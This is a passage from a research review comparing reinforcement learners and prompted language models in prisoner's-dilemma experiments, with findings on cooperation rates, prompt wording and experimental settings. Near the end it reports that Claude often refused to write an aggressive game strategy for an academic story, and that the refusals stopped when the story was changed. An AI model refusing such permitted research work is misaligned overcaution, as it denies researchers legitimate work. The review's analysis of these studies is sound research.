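A high cooperation rate can also be an artefact of too little exploration. Geng and colleagues found that in a donation game played once, where defecting is always better, learners can hover around a point where both actions appear equally valuable and cooperate more than half the time. This can happen when the learners start with optimistic value estimates and their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. If the benefit is four times the cost,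 the threshold is 0.5. The agents misjudge the value of defecting and explore too little to correct the error, so defection in single-round games is only nearly guaranteed.

Learners may not need to react to each other if the environment responds to their actions. Geng and colleagues also study a donation game with a productive and a degraded state, in which any defection leads to the degraded state and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Each agent sees only the current state. Cooperating in both states is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds c/(b₁ − b₂), where c is the cost of cooperating and b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the productive and degraded states. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. In these simulations, agents consistently learned to cooperate after starting as defectors.

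### Paying agents for the other player's gains

Researchers can also get cooperation by changing the reward. Suppose each agent receives its own payoff plus w times the other player's. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator then yields 3 + 3w and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5w and defecting yields 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. When w is above 2/3, an agent therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, and the game is no longer a dilemma for it.

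An extra reward can raise cooperation without representing concern for others. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents received an additional reward from a simulated encounter with themselves. This raised cooperation, which peaked when the extra reward had a weight of 0.8 and fell at larger weights. The reward alone did not get the agents to agree on what the game's reputation labels meant, but planting a few agents in the population to promote cooperation helped. When these agents made up 5 per cent of the population and the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, a weight of 0.6 was enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

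Agents trained on a shared reward can be exploited because they have no reason to retaliate. Duque and colleagues tested this using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, in a game where two players simultaneously claim items that they value differently. Agents trained on their own reward claimed as much of every item as they could and did badly against each other. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them, and they did not learn to stop cooperating.

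### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its own actions change what the other player learns. The first method of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA, as Duque and colleagues describe it, increases

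V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that an independent learner in the partner's place would take to increase V₂. That step depends on θ₁. If the first player tends to return cooperation for cooperation, for instance, the partner's return goes up when it cooperates, and its next step goes in that direction. LOLA looks for values of θ₁ that produce such helpful steps.

Calculating the effect of an imagined update is expensive. Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, replaces it with a product of advantages. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the player's average in that situation. The first player computes a modified advantage for its action in round t,

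A* = A₁(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds] × A₂(t)

and makes the action more likely if A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, and β sets how strongly the partner's advantage counts.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the player and 1.5 for the partner. If earlier rounds went well for the player, with a discounted sum of 2, then A* = −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.7 and the move becomes more likely. If they went badly, with a sum of −2, then A* = −3.7 and it becomes less likely. Under this rule, the player favours a partner that has treated it well and punishes one that has treated it badly, even though its reward is only its own payoff.

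Averaged over ten random seeds, small recurrent networks trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in sixteen-round iterated prisoner's dilemmas, with the full history as input. The Coin Game is played on a three-by-three grid, where taking the other player's coin earns 1 point and deducts 3 from that player. Agents trained on it cooperated with copies of themselves and did not let a constant defector exploit them.

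The larger test was a seven-player version of Commons Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that over-harvested. Duque and colleagues scored the average harvest of the five on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an exploitative agent trained for a billion steps. Their agent scored 1.78 in one scenario and 1.48 in the other, an average of 1.63. It outperformed all the baselines, including selfish PPO and PPO with summed rewards, and its groups kept more apple bushes alive for longer. Following the rules of a contest, the reported score is from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may well do worse.

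Opponent shaping does not remove the defecting equilibrium. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero when both players are already at a Nash equilibrium, so the method can only influence which equilibrium the agents reach when they start away from one. It also requires the partner's rewards during training to estimate the partner's advantage, and an independent learner does not have access to these.

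### A fair baseline

For a comparison with prompted models, the basic reinforcement-learning baseline should be a pair of independent learners with separate tables or networks. Exploration should fade out during training, because a learner whose partner moves at random in half of all rounds has a harder problem than a prompted model, which does not have to learn against such a partner. No single setting is the natural one, so experimenters should vary the exploration schedule, the learning rate and the starting values, and report the share of pairs that cooperate under each setting.

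The choice of payoffs also matters. Lowering the temptation from 5 to 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma of Leibo and colleagues, reduces the minimum discount factor for sustaining Pavlov from 1 to 1/2. Learners with one round of memory and a discount factor of 0.9 can then sustain this cooperative strategy, which they could not before. A study that uses only the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 will therefore overstate such learners' tendency to defect.

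Experimenters should also read the learned strategy from the table and play it against a constant defector, because pairs with the same cooperation rate can differ greatly in how they respond to exploitation. Learners trained on a team reward are useful only for showing how much the group could earn.

An opponent-shaping agent is a more demanding baseline than an independent learner. It is also closer to a prompted language model in one respect, since both have information about the other player's payoffs. If a language model cooperates more than an independent learner, part of the difference may come from knowing those payoffs.

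## What language models bring to the prisoner's dilemma from training

A prompted model's first move depends only on its training and the prompt. Training also affects what the model does after its partner defects and whether it ever cooperates again, and models differ widely in both.

### Older models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against three simple programs. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest was GPT-4. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, letters stood for the moves, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

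GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, and it cooperated in all ten rounds when it played a copy of itself. But it cooperated once and then defected nine times in a row against a program that defects only in the first round. GPT-4 remained this unforgiving under most changes to the labels, units and cover story, but it started to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

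Akata and colleagues rightly call this behaviour unforgiving, but they also call it selfish, which is doubtful. Against a partner who cooperates no matter what, defecting earns 10 points a round instead of 8, so the nine defections did raise GPT-4's score. But GPT-4 never defected against a program that cooperates in every round, not even in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. It scored 80 points when it could have scored 100. Grim trigger would have done the same, since it never defects first. GPT-4 exploited a cooperative partner from the start only when the prompt told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

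The other models differed widely in how often they defected, so even these early models had no common disposition. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected, even against a program that always did, and so scored 0 points against it. Claude 2 defected in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds against every opponent.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting. The prompt told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and showed it the last ten rounds. Because these opponents don't react to the model's moves, defecting in every round earns the most at every setting, but the model has to work that out from the history.

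All three models were rarely the first to defect, but they reacted differently to hostility:

- Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated nearly always.
- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time. It switched to mostly cooperating when they did so about 60 to 70 per cent of the time.
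- GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time even with hostile opponents, and did not reach full cooperation with an opponent that never defected.

The title's comparison with humans is less well supported than these results, because Fontana and colleagues took the human figures from earlier experiments in which people played each other rather than a random program.

They also found evidence that a model's cooperation rate may not reflect a disposition to cooperate. Against a constant defector, Llama 2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the full history instead of the last ten rounds, it then drifted back toward cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. Trimming the prompt removed the effect, so the model was probably handling long prompts badly rather than following a norm of kindness.

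### Newer models, round by round

Affonso's data on recent models are the most detailed. In Affonso's ten-round games, the prompt described the payoffs in words and listed all earlier rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for three models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
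| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7 | below 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Opus 4.6 opens with cooperation and then mostly reciprocates. Gemini 3 Pro does much the same through round 9, when it still cooperates more than half the time, but always defects in the last round. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after its partner defects (22.2 per cent) than after its partner cooperates (14.3 per cent), so a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

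Affonso cites human cooperation rates of about 37 per cent in single-round games and 10 to 20 per cent in the last round of games with a known end. Opus 4.6's last-round rate is well above that range, and Gemini 3 Pro's is below it.

These numbers pool ten games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. One of those four has a temptation of 7 and a reward of 3, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 a round, more than they would get from steady cooperation. Defecting in that game is therefore not always uncooperative. The frontier models played each pairing only once. The paper also reports more trials for one part of its design (54,560) than for the whole (51,906), so small differences should carry little weight.

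Affonso classes the Claude models as strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders because the Claude models cooperated slightly more often after a defection. That rate can't distinguish the two types, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after a defection. They differ only once the partner has gone back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. Akata and colleagues used a program that defects once, which tests for this difference. Affonso's published rates don't measure it, so it is unclear whether the newest models are more forgiving than GPT-4 was.

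The last-round figure for Opus 4.6 is also ambiguous. Its opponents were fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and by round 10 it had presumably stopped cooperating with the worst of them. If its partners cooperated in 59 per cent of ninth rounds, its usual rates of cooperation after a partner cooperates (92.8 per cent) or defects (4.5 per cent) would give 0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5, or about 57 per cent, which matches its actual last-round rate. So Opus 4.6 may treat the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation in itself, but admits that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round.

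Models also tend to cooperate when they write a whole strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the approach of Willis and colleagues with newer models, which were told to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. On a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation between two neutral strategies was 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini and practically 1 for Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these neutral strategies cooperated much less with an aggressive strategy from the same model. Cooperation fell to 0.02 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.29 for Claude 4.6, but only to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

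### Recent models defect when there is only one round

*CoopEval* provides the main evidence against the idea that language models are naturally cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues tested six model settings: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with a little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. Every model played every other model and itself, three times per combination. The prompt did not name the games, labelled the actions A0 and A1, and told the model to maximise its own points. The model gave a probability for each action, and a program used these to draw its move.

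The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the share of moves that were cooperative, and subtracting 1 from it gives the cooperation rate.

In the single-round game that average was 1.097, which means that the models cooperated about 10 per cent of the time. Nearly all of this cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models. The paper's detailed results show that it cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, although the summary describes every modern model as defecting throughout. One model in six cooperating half the time would by itself produce an overall rate of about 8 per cent.

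The models were explicitly told to maximise their own points, which in a single round means defecting. A model that defected was therefore following its instructions, and might behave differently without them. The evidence on reasoning is also limited, because Qwen and GPT-4o count as non-reasoning models but the prompt asked both to think step by step before answering. Only Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had to answer immediately. It also defected, which is useful evidence, but from only one model.

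The study then changed the rules in several ways, each of which can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, each round brings a new partner, and the model sees that partner's record. In a richer version it also sees the records of the partner's earlier partners.
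- Under mediation, the models propose and vote on a mediator with a public plan, such as "cooperate if both players delegate to me, otherwise defect". Each then decides whether to delegate.
- Under contracts, they propose and vote on payments that depend on the moves. For example, a defector might have to pay a cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 from defecting back.

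The first column of results below comes from the average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The second shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across all four games. The third gives results for the prisoner's dilemma after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Rules | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Share of possible gain, four games | Cooperation after selection, prisoner's dilemma |
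|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 98% |
| Reputation | 41% | 32% | not computed |
| Reputation, richer records | 36% | 23% | not computed |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% | 100% |

With the same models, payoffs and selfish goal, cooperation rose from 10 per cent in a single round to 77 per cent when the game could continue. A fixed habit of being nice would have raised cooperation in the single round too. The models also gave mostly self-interested explanations, which is further evidence against such a habit.

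Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. Mutual defection is an equilibrium under all of these rules, and in theory cooperation is possible with richer reputation records, just as it is with repetition. Yet the models cooperated far less with new partners, and less still when they saw more of a partner's past. They also hardly responded to the expected length of the game. Cooperation was 86, 77 and 84 per cent when the chance of another round was 70, 80 and 90 per cent, respectively. All three chances of another round are above the 50 per cent that grim trigger needs with these payoffs, so a calculating player could behave like this too.

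Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about 70 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively, in Affonso's ten-round games, but they nearly always defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. The stated goal also differed between the studies, but repetition alone made a large difference when the goal stayed the same.

### Where the tendency comes from

Human text, instruction tuning and training for reasoning could each have produced these habits. The best test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. The two such comparisons described earlier, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos and in *Coopshift*, don't support instruction tuning as the source. Both used fairly small models, so it is hard to say whether their results hold for a model like Opus 4.6.

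Affonso did not test base models and relies on indirect evidence from successive releases. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and 56.8 (3), but fell across OpenAI's models. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation also fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. All of these models played the same set of opponents.

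These shifts in opposite directions must come from something each developer does differently, because human writing did not become much kinder or crueller between the releases. Post-training is the obvious candidate, though developers also change their training data, model sizes and reasoning methods between releases. *Coopshift* reports an average drop in cooperation after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation because post-training may raise cooperation at one company and lower it at another.

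The gap between Anthropic's small and large models is weaker evidence. The Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time and the larger ones 69 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso takes this as a sign that more capable models cooperate more, but only the Haiku models played other language models, some of which nearly always defected.

Turning reasoning on or off made little difference in two studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time in one mode and 39.8 per cent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points a round with or without reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their models defected more when they reasoned step by step, but those models had started from full cooperation under the labels "Cooperate"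 and "Defect", so their cooperation rate had more room to drop.

Comparing a model's play with reasoning switched on and off reveals little about the effect of training on reasoning, because the model has had that training in both modes. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all modern models, including those sold as non-reasoning models, on written-out reasoning from earlier models. That would explain why Gemini 3 Flash defects in a single round even when it has to answer immediately, and why the older GPT-4o often does not. Nobody has tested this directly in these games. A fair test would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included such reasoning.

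Most likely, language models learn from text how the repeated game works, including strategies like tit-for-tat, and each developer's later training determines how readily they cooperate.

### Beside the Q-learners

None of these studies trained a Q-learner alongside its language models, so any comparison between the two has to use results from separate experiments. The table shows how well the games match. The last column gives the value that the discount factor must exceed for Q-learners with one round of memory to sustain cooperation by playing Pavlov.

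| Study | Payoffs | Horizon | Goal in the prompt | Pavlov needs γ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues (Q-learners) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Endless, γ = 0.9 | No prompt | 1 (impossible) |
| Affonso | 5, 3, 1, 0 and three variants | Ten rounds, known end | None reported | 1 (impossible) for 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | Ten rounds, known end | None | 0.67 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 3, 2, 1, 0 | One round, or an 80% chance of another | Maximise own points | 1 (impossible) |

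Affonso's standard game has the same payoffs as the run in which independent Q-learners ended up always defecting. Unlike that run, it has a known last round, which makes cooperation harder to justify and the Claude models' cooperation more striking. But the Q-learners faced another learner that moved at random half the time, while the frontier models faced fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. A patient Q-learner can also learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, so much of the gap in cooperation might disappear if both faced the same fixed opponents.

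Under Akata and colleagues' payoffs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain the Pavlov strategy, so constant defection is the wrong benchmark for GPT-4.

These problems mostly go away in a single-round game. Defecting is better whatever the exact payoffs, there is no horizon to match, and a well-trained independent learner nearly always defects. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, apart from GPT-4o, also nearly always defect, at least when the prompt tells them to maximise their own points.

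*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, citing Fontana and colleagues' results on Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. This is no longer true of language models in general, and Claude 2 was already an exception. But in repeated games, Anthropic's larger models and the Gemini 3 models usually open with cooperation and keep cooperating with a partner who does the same, without any training on the game. Two independent learners have to discover this pattern by trial and error, and under many settings they never do. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are no more cooperative than those learners, even in repeated play.

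## How much the wording of the prompt decides

Changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same can change how often a prompted model cooperates, but it makes no difference to a Q-learner. The size of the effect depends on the prompted model and on what the experimenter changes.

The table shows the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 under two prompts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used both pairs of action labels in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. The sentences around the labels are illustrative.

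| Your payoff, other's payoff | Standard wording | Moral wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | You both cooperate | You both cooperate fairly |
| 0, 5 | You cooperate and the other player defects | You cooperate fairly and the other player exploits you |
| 5, 0 | You defect and the other player cooperates | You exploit the other player, who cooperates fairly |
| 1, 1 | You both defect | You exploit each other |

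Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had copies of four models play each other for ten rounds, with 30 games per wording. They also tested a third wording, which stressed risk. The largest gap in cooperation between any two wordings was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 9.0 points, which could be due to chance. The moral wording tended to produce the most cooperation.

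### Names, labels and cover stories

Neutral labels can have a larger effect than moral ones. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the labels to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell by at least half. Removing the game's name changed nothing, so hiding the name alone does little to disguise the game.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business story with one about sharing between friends. The friendly story raised cooperation by 30.7 points, averaged over three models. That figure is based on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not on new games, and includes a conservative 30 per cent reduction. It also pools four games, including one where cooperating is always the better move, so it is not an estimate for the prisoner's dilemma.

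Whether such an effect is an artefact is debatable. People would also share more with a friend than with a business rival, and the word "friend" carries information about the relationship that the payoffs leave out. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that alter the social situation from changes that should not matter, such as turning a paragraph into a list. A researcher who finds an effect of the first kind should limit the claim to that situation, while an effect of the second kind means that the result depends on the implementation.

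### Moral stakes in MoralSim

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, built a test called MoralSim around changes of the first kind. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, each in a neutral version and three moral ones. In the moral versions, the players were business partners who could misreport their earnings, AI companies that could violate users' privacy, or manufacturers that could use a harmful formula. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

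In the privacy story, two companies compete for a month's 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the number of new users to 60, and each company gets 30. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. They do not include any harm to the users whose data the companies misuse.

The table gives the average percentage of cooperation over both games. In the public-goods game, cooperation is the share of the endowment that the model contributed.

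| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions and earned less as a result. The opponents in these runs always cooperated or always defected, so the models could not gain anything later by cooperating. The extra cooperation is therefore more plausibly a moral response to the story than a strategic one.

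The models may not have been weighing harm, though. For most of them, cooperation was highest in the story about misreported earnings, where only the partner suffers, and lowest in the privacy story, where outsiders suffer. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, because the earnings story is about partners and the other two are about competitors.

Three paraphrases of each of two prompts changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 points on average. This is reassuring, but DeepSeek-R1 cooperated so rarely overall that its cooperation may not have been able to fall much further.

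### Personas and goals

Ye and colleagues found cooperation far less stable when they changed the layout of a persona, the part of the prompt that tells a model who it is. They presented their persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The largest gap in cooperation between any two layouts was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

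If the three versions mean the same thing, the 75-point gap is the clearest evidence for the interface explanation. An answer that was still invalid after one retry counted as defection, so a confusing layout would have lowered a model's score. But such confusion probably explains little of the gap in models this capable.

Self-play exaggerates how much the layout changes each decision. Against four fixed strategies, the same switch from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average. Retaliation can amplify differences in this way. If two players use grim trigger but each defects without provocation with a probability of 1 per cent per round, they cooperate about 91 per cent of the time over ten rounds. If that probability is 20 per cent, they cooperate only 22 per cent of the time. A 19-point difference in unprovoked defection thus becomes a 69-point difference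 in cooperation. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and was less sensitive to layout in self-play.

There is less evidence on how a persona's content affects play. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave four small models twenty personas and had them talk and play with GPT-4.1 mini. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds. Kind and dutiful personas were the most cooperative, while analytical ones were more likely to exploit their partner, though only two of the twenty were analytical. Without a comparison to the same models playing with no persona, we cannot tell how much the personas affected cooperation.

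The stated goal should matter more than any of this. A model that follows an instruction to maximise the group's total payoff should always cooperate, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' Q-learners did once their reward was the pair's average payoff.

The language-model experiments described here don't test this. Fontana and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues asked for a high individual score, and Backmann and colleagues set no goal. Asking a model for a high individual score doesn't determine how it plays a repeated game. GPT-5.2 was given that goal under every layout of its persona, including the one with 98.2 per cent cooperation.

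### Language and the last round

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the same ten-round game in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They conclude that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study of five languages in which English prompts led to more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones.

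The direction of the effect in Huynh and colleagues' study is uncertain because their description of the game is inconsistent. They list the numbers 10, 6, 2 and 0 as payoffs and call Option A defection, but with those payoffs Option A would be the cooperative move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which uses the same testing framework, treats such numbers as penalties, which would make the labels correct. The languages differ under either interpretation, but reading the numbers as penalties instead of payoffs reverses which language is more cooperative.

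Huynh and colleagues told their models that the game had ten rounds, and the models defected more near the end. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Affonso's games. To measure the effect of knowing the last round, an experimenter would have to run the same game with and without an announced end. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) announces no end and instead gives the model the probability of another round. A probability of 90 per cent would give the same expected length as a ten-round game.

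Announcing the last round has no effect on a Q-learner whose state is the previous pair of moves. Its table has no separate entry for the last round, so it can't learn to defect only in that round.

### Strategies written to order

Willis and colleagues tested both attitude and cover story by having models write complete strategies. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. GPT-4o then turned all of them into Python code. There were three styles:

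- The default prompt described the game directly.
- The refine prompt also had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
- The prose prompt presented a situation such as a trade negotiation, and only afterwards asked the model to adapt its plan to the game.

The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other 99 per cent of the time, and its aggressive ones 30 per cent. Changing the cover story made less difference than changing the attitude from neutral to aggressive. When two of GPT-4o's neutral strategies played each other, each averaged 2.99 points per round under the default prompt and 2.93 under the prose prompt. For Claude, the figures were 2.98 and 2.63.

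In a second set of matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to the opposite. Such mistakes hurt strategies that retaliate, such as tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players would reach each of the four outcomes equally often and earn 2.25 per round, while two players who always try to cooperate would earn 2.89. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62 with each other under the default prompt, so they recovered from mistakes better than tit-for-tat does. Claude's earned only 2.07. The prose prompt raised Claude's result to 2.51, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a mistake in a story about people than in a list of moves.

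Willis and colleagues then simulated selection among twelve players. In each generation, everyone played everyone else, and a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. Each run ended when only one attitude was left. If an attitude has no advantage, its chance of winning should equal its initial share of the population, which is 33 per cent with four players of each kind and 67 per cent for aggression when eight players start out aggressive. The table shows how often aggression won in 100 runs with GPT-4o's strategies.

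| Prompt | Four aggressive players, no noise | Four, noise | Eight aggressive players, no noise | Eight, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |

Aggression did worse than chance when the strategies started in equal numbers, but when it started in the majority, its success depended on the prompt. Under the default prompt, aggression was the best reply to an aggressive player, so an aggressive majority could sustain itself. Under the prose prompt, cooperative strategies scored higher even against aggressive ones, and without noise, aggression won about half as often as under the default prompt. Noise removed most of that difference, possibly because it makes deliberate defection look like a mistake. With 100 runs per setting, differences of less than about 13 percentage points could be due to chance.

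Claude's default strategies were worse at aggression. Without noise, aggression won 4 per cent of the time from an even start and 36 per cent from a majority. An early version of the prose prompt was about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

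### Recognising a famous game

The models that Willis and colleagues used seemed to recognise the prisoner's dilemma even under the prose prompt. A model that recognises the game may reproduce a textbook answer, which is to defect in a single round and to play tit-for-tat, the famous strategy, in the repeated game. Recognition could therefore lower cooperation in one experiment and raise it in another.

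*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that contests between language models are too new to be in the literature, which makes pure recall less likely. But a model can play tit-for-tat from memory without having read about its opponent.

Disguising a game helps only if the experimenter also measures whether models still recognise it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) presents noughts and crosses in other forms, including a number puzzle with the same structure, and counts how often a model's reasoning names the original game. In a harder form of the puzzle, one Gemini 3.1 model named the game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries but still played almost perfectly, so its skill did not seem to depend on recognising the game. The count is a lower bound on recognition, since a model can recognise a game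 without mentioning it.

The prisoner's dilemma needs a further control, because it has no agreed correct move against an unknown partner. An experimenter could keep the famous story but change the payoffs so that cooperating is always better. A model that still defects is probably repeating the textbook answer, while a switch to cooperation would show at least that the payoffs affect the model's choice.

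### The learner's own arbitrary settings

Reinforcement learners also have arbitrary settings, which can change their results as much as prompt wording changes a language model's. Kasberger and colleagues raised or lowered cooperation by about 30 points by changing only how much the learners explored. Ye and colleagues accept the more general objection that every empirical method is sensitive to something. They reply that other fields have developed routines for checking this sensitivity, and that research on language-model agents needs its own.

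Changing the scale of the rewards leaves the dilemma unchanged, but it can change the result if the starting values in the Q-table stay the same. If the payoffs and starting values are all multiplied by ten, every later value is too, and the learner makes the same choices. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, constant mutual defection is worth 10, so starting values between 0 and 1 are pessimistic. Dividing the payoffs by 20 makes mutual defection worth only 0.5, so about half of the same starting values become optimistic, which can help learners discover cooperation.

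The scale of the payoffs should not affect language models either, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative change when it multiplied the payoffs by 3 or 10. Huynh and colleagues used multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10 and report that cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs.

The discount factor belongs in a different category, because changing it changes the problem itself.

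Both kinds of agent can shift by tens of points for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The trained agent's sensitivity is easier to study because exploration rates and starting values are numbers that a researcher can vary in even steps, and theory sometimes predicts the result. Wordings have no such scale, and nobody could have predicted from theory that a bulleted list would make GPT-5.2 defect. The effect also has to be measured separately for each model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacted to the same change.

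### How many prompts and seeds

A seed sets the random draws in a run, so repeating a prompt with new seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Ye and colleagues tested the switch from paragraph to list with 30 seeds per layout, which gave a margin of error of about 13 points. Comparisons with similar variation would need about 52 seeds for a margin of 10 points and over 200 for a margin of 5.

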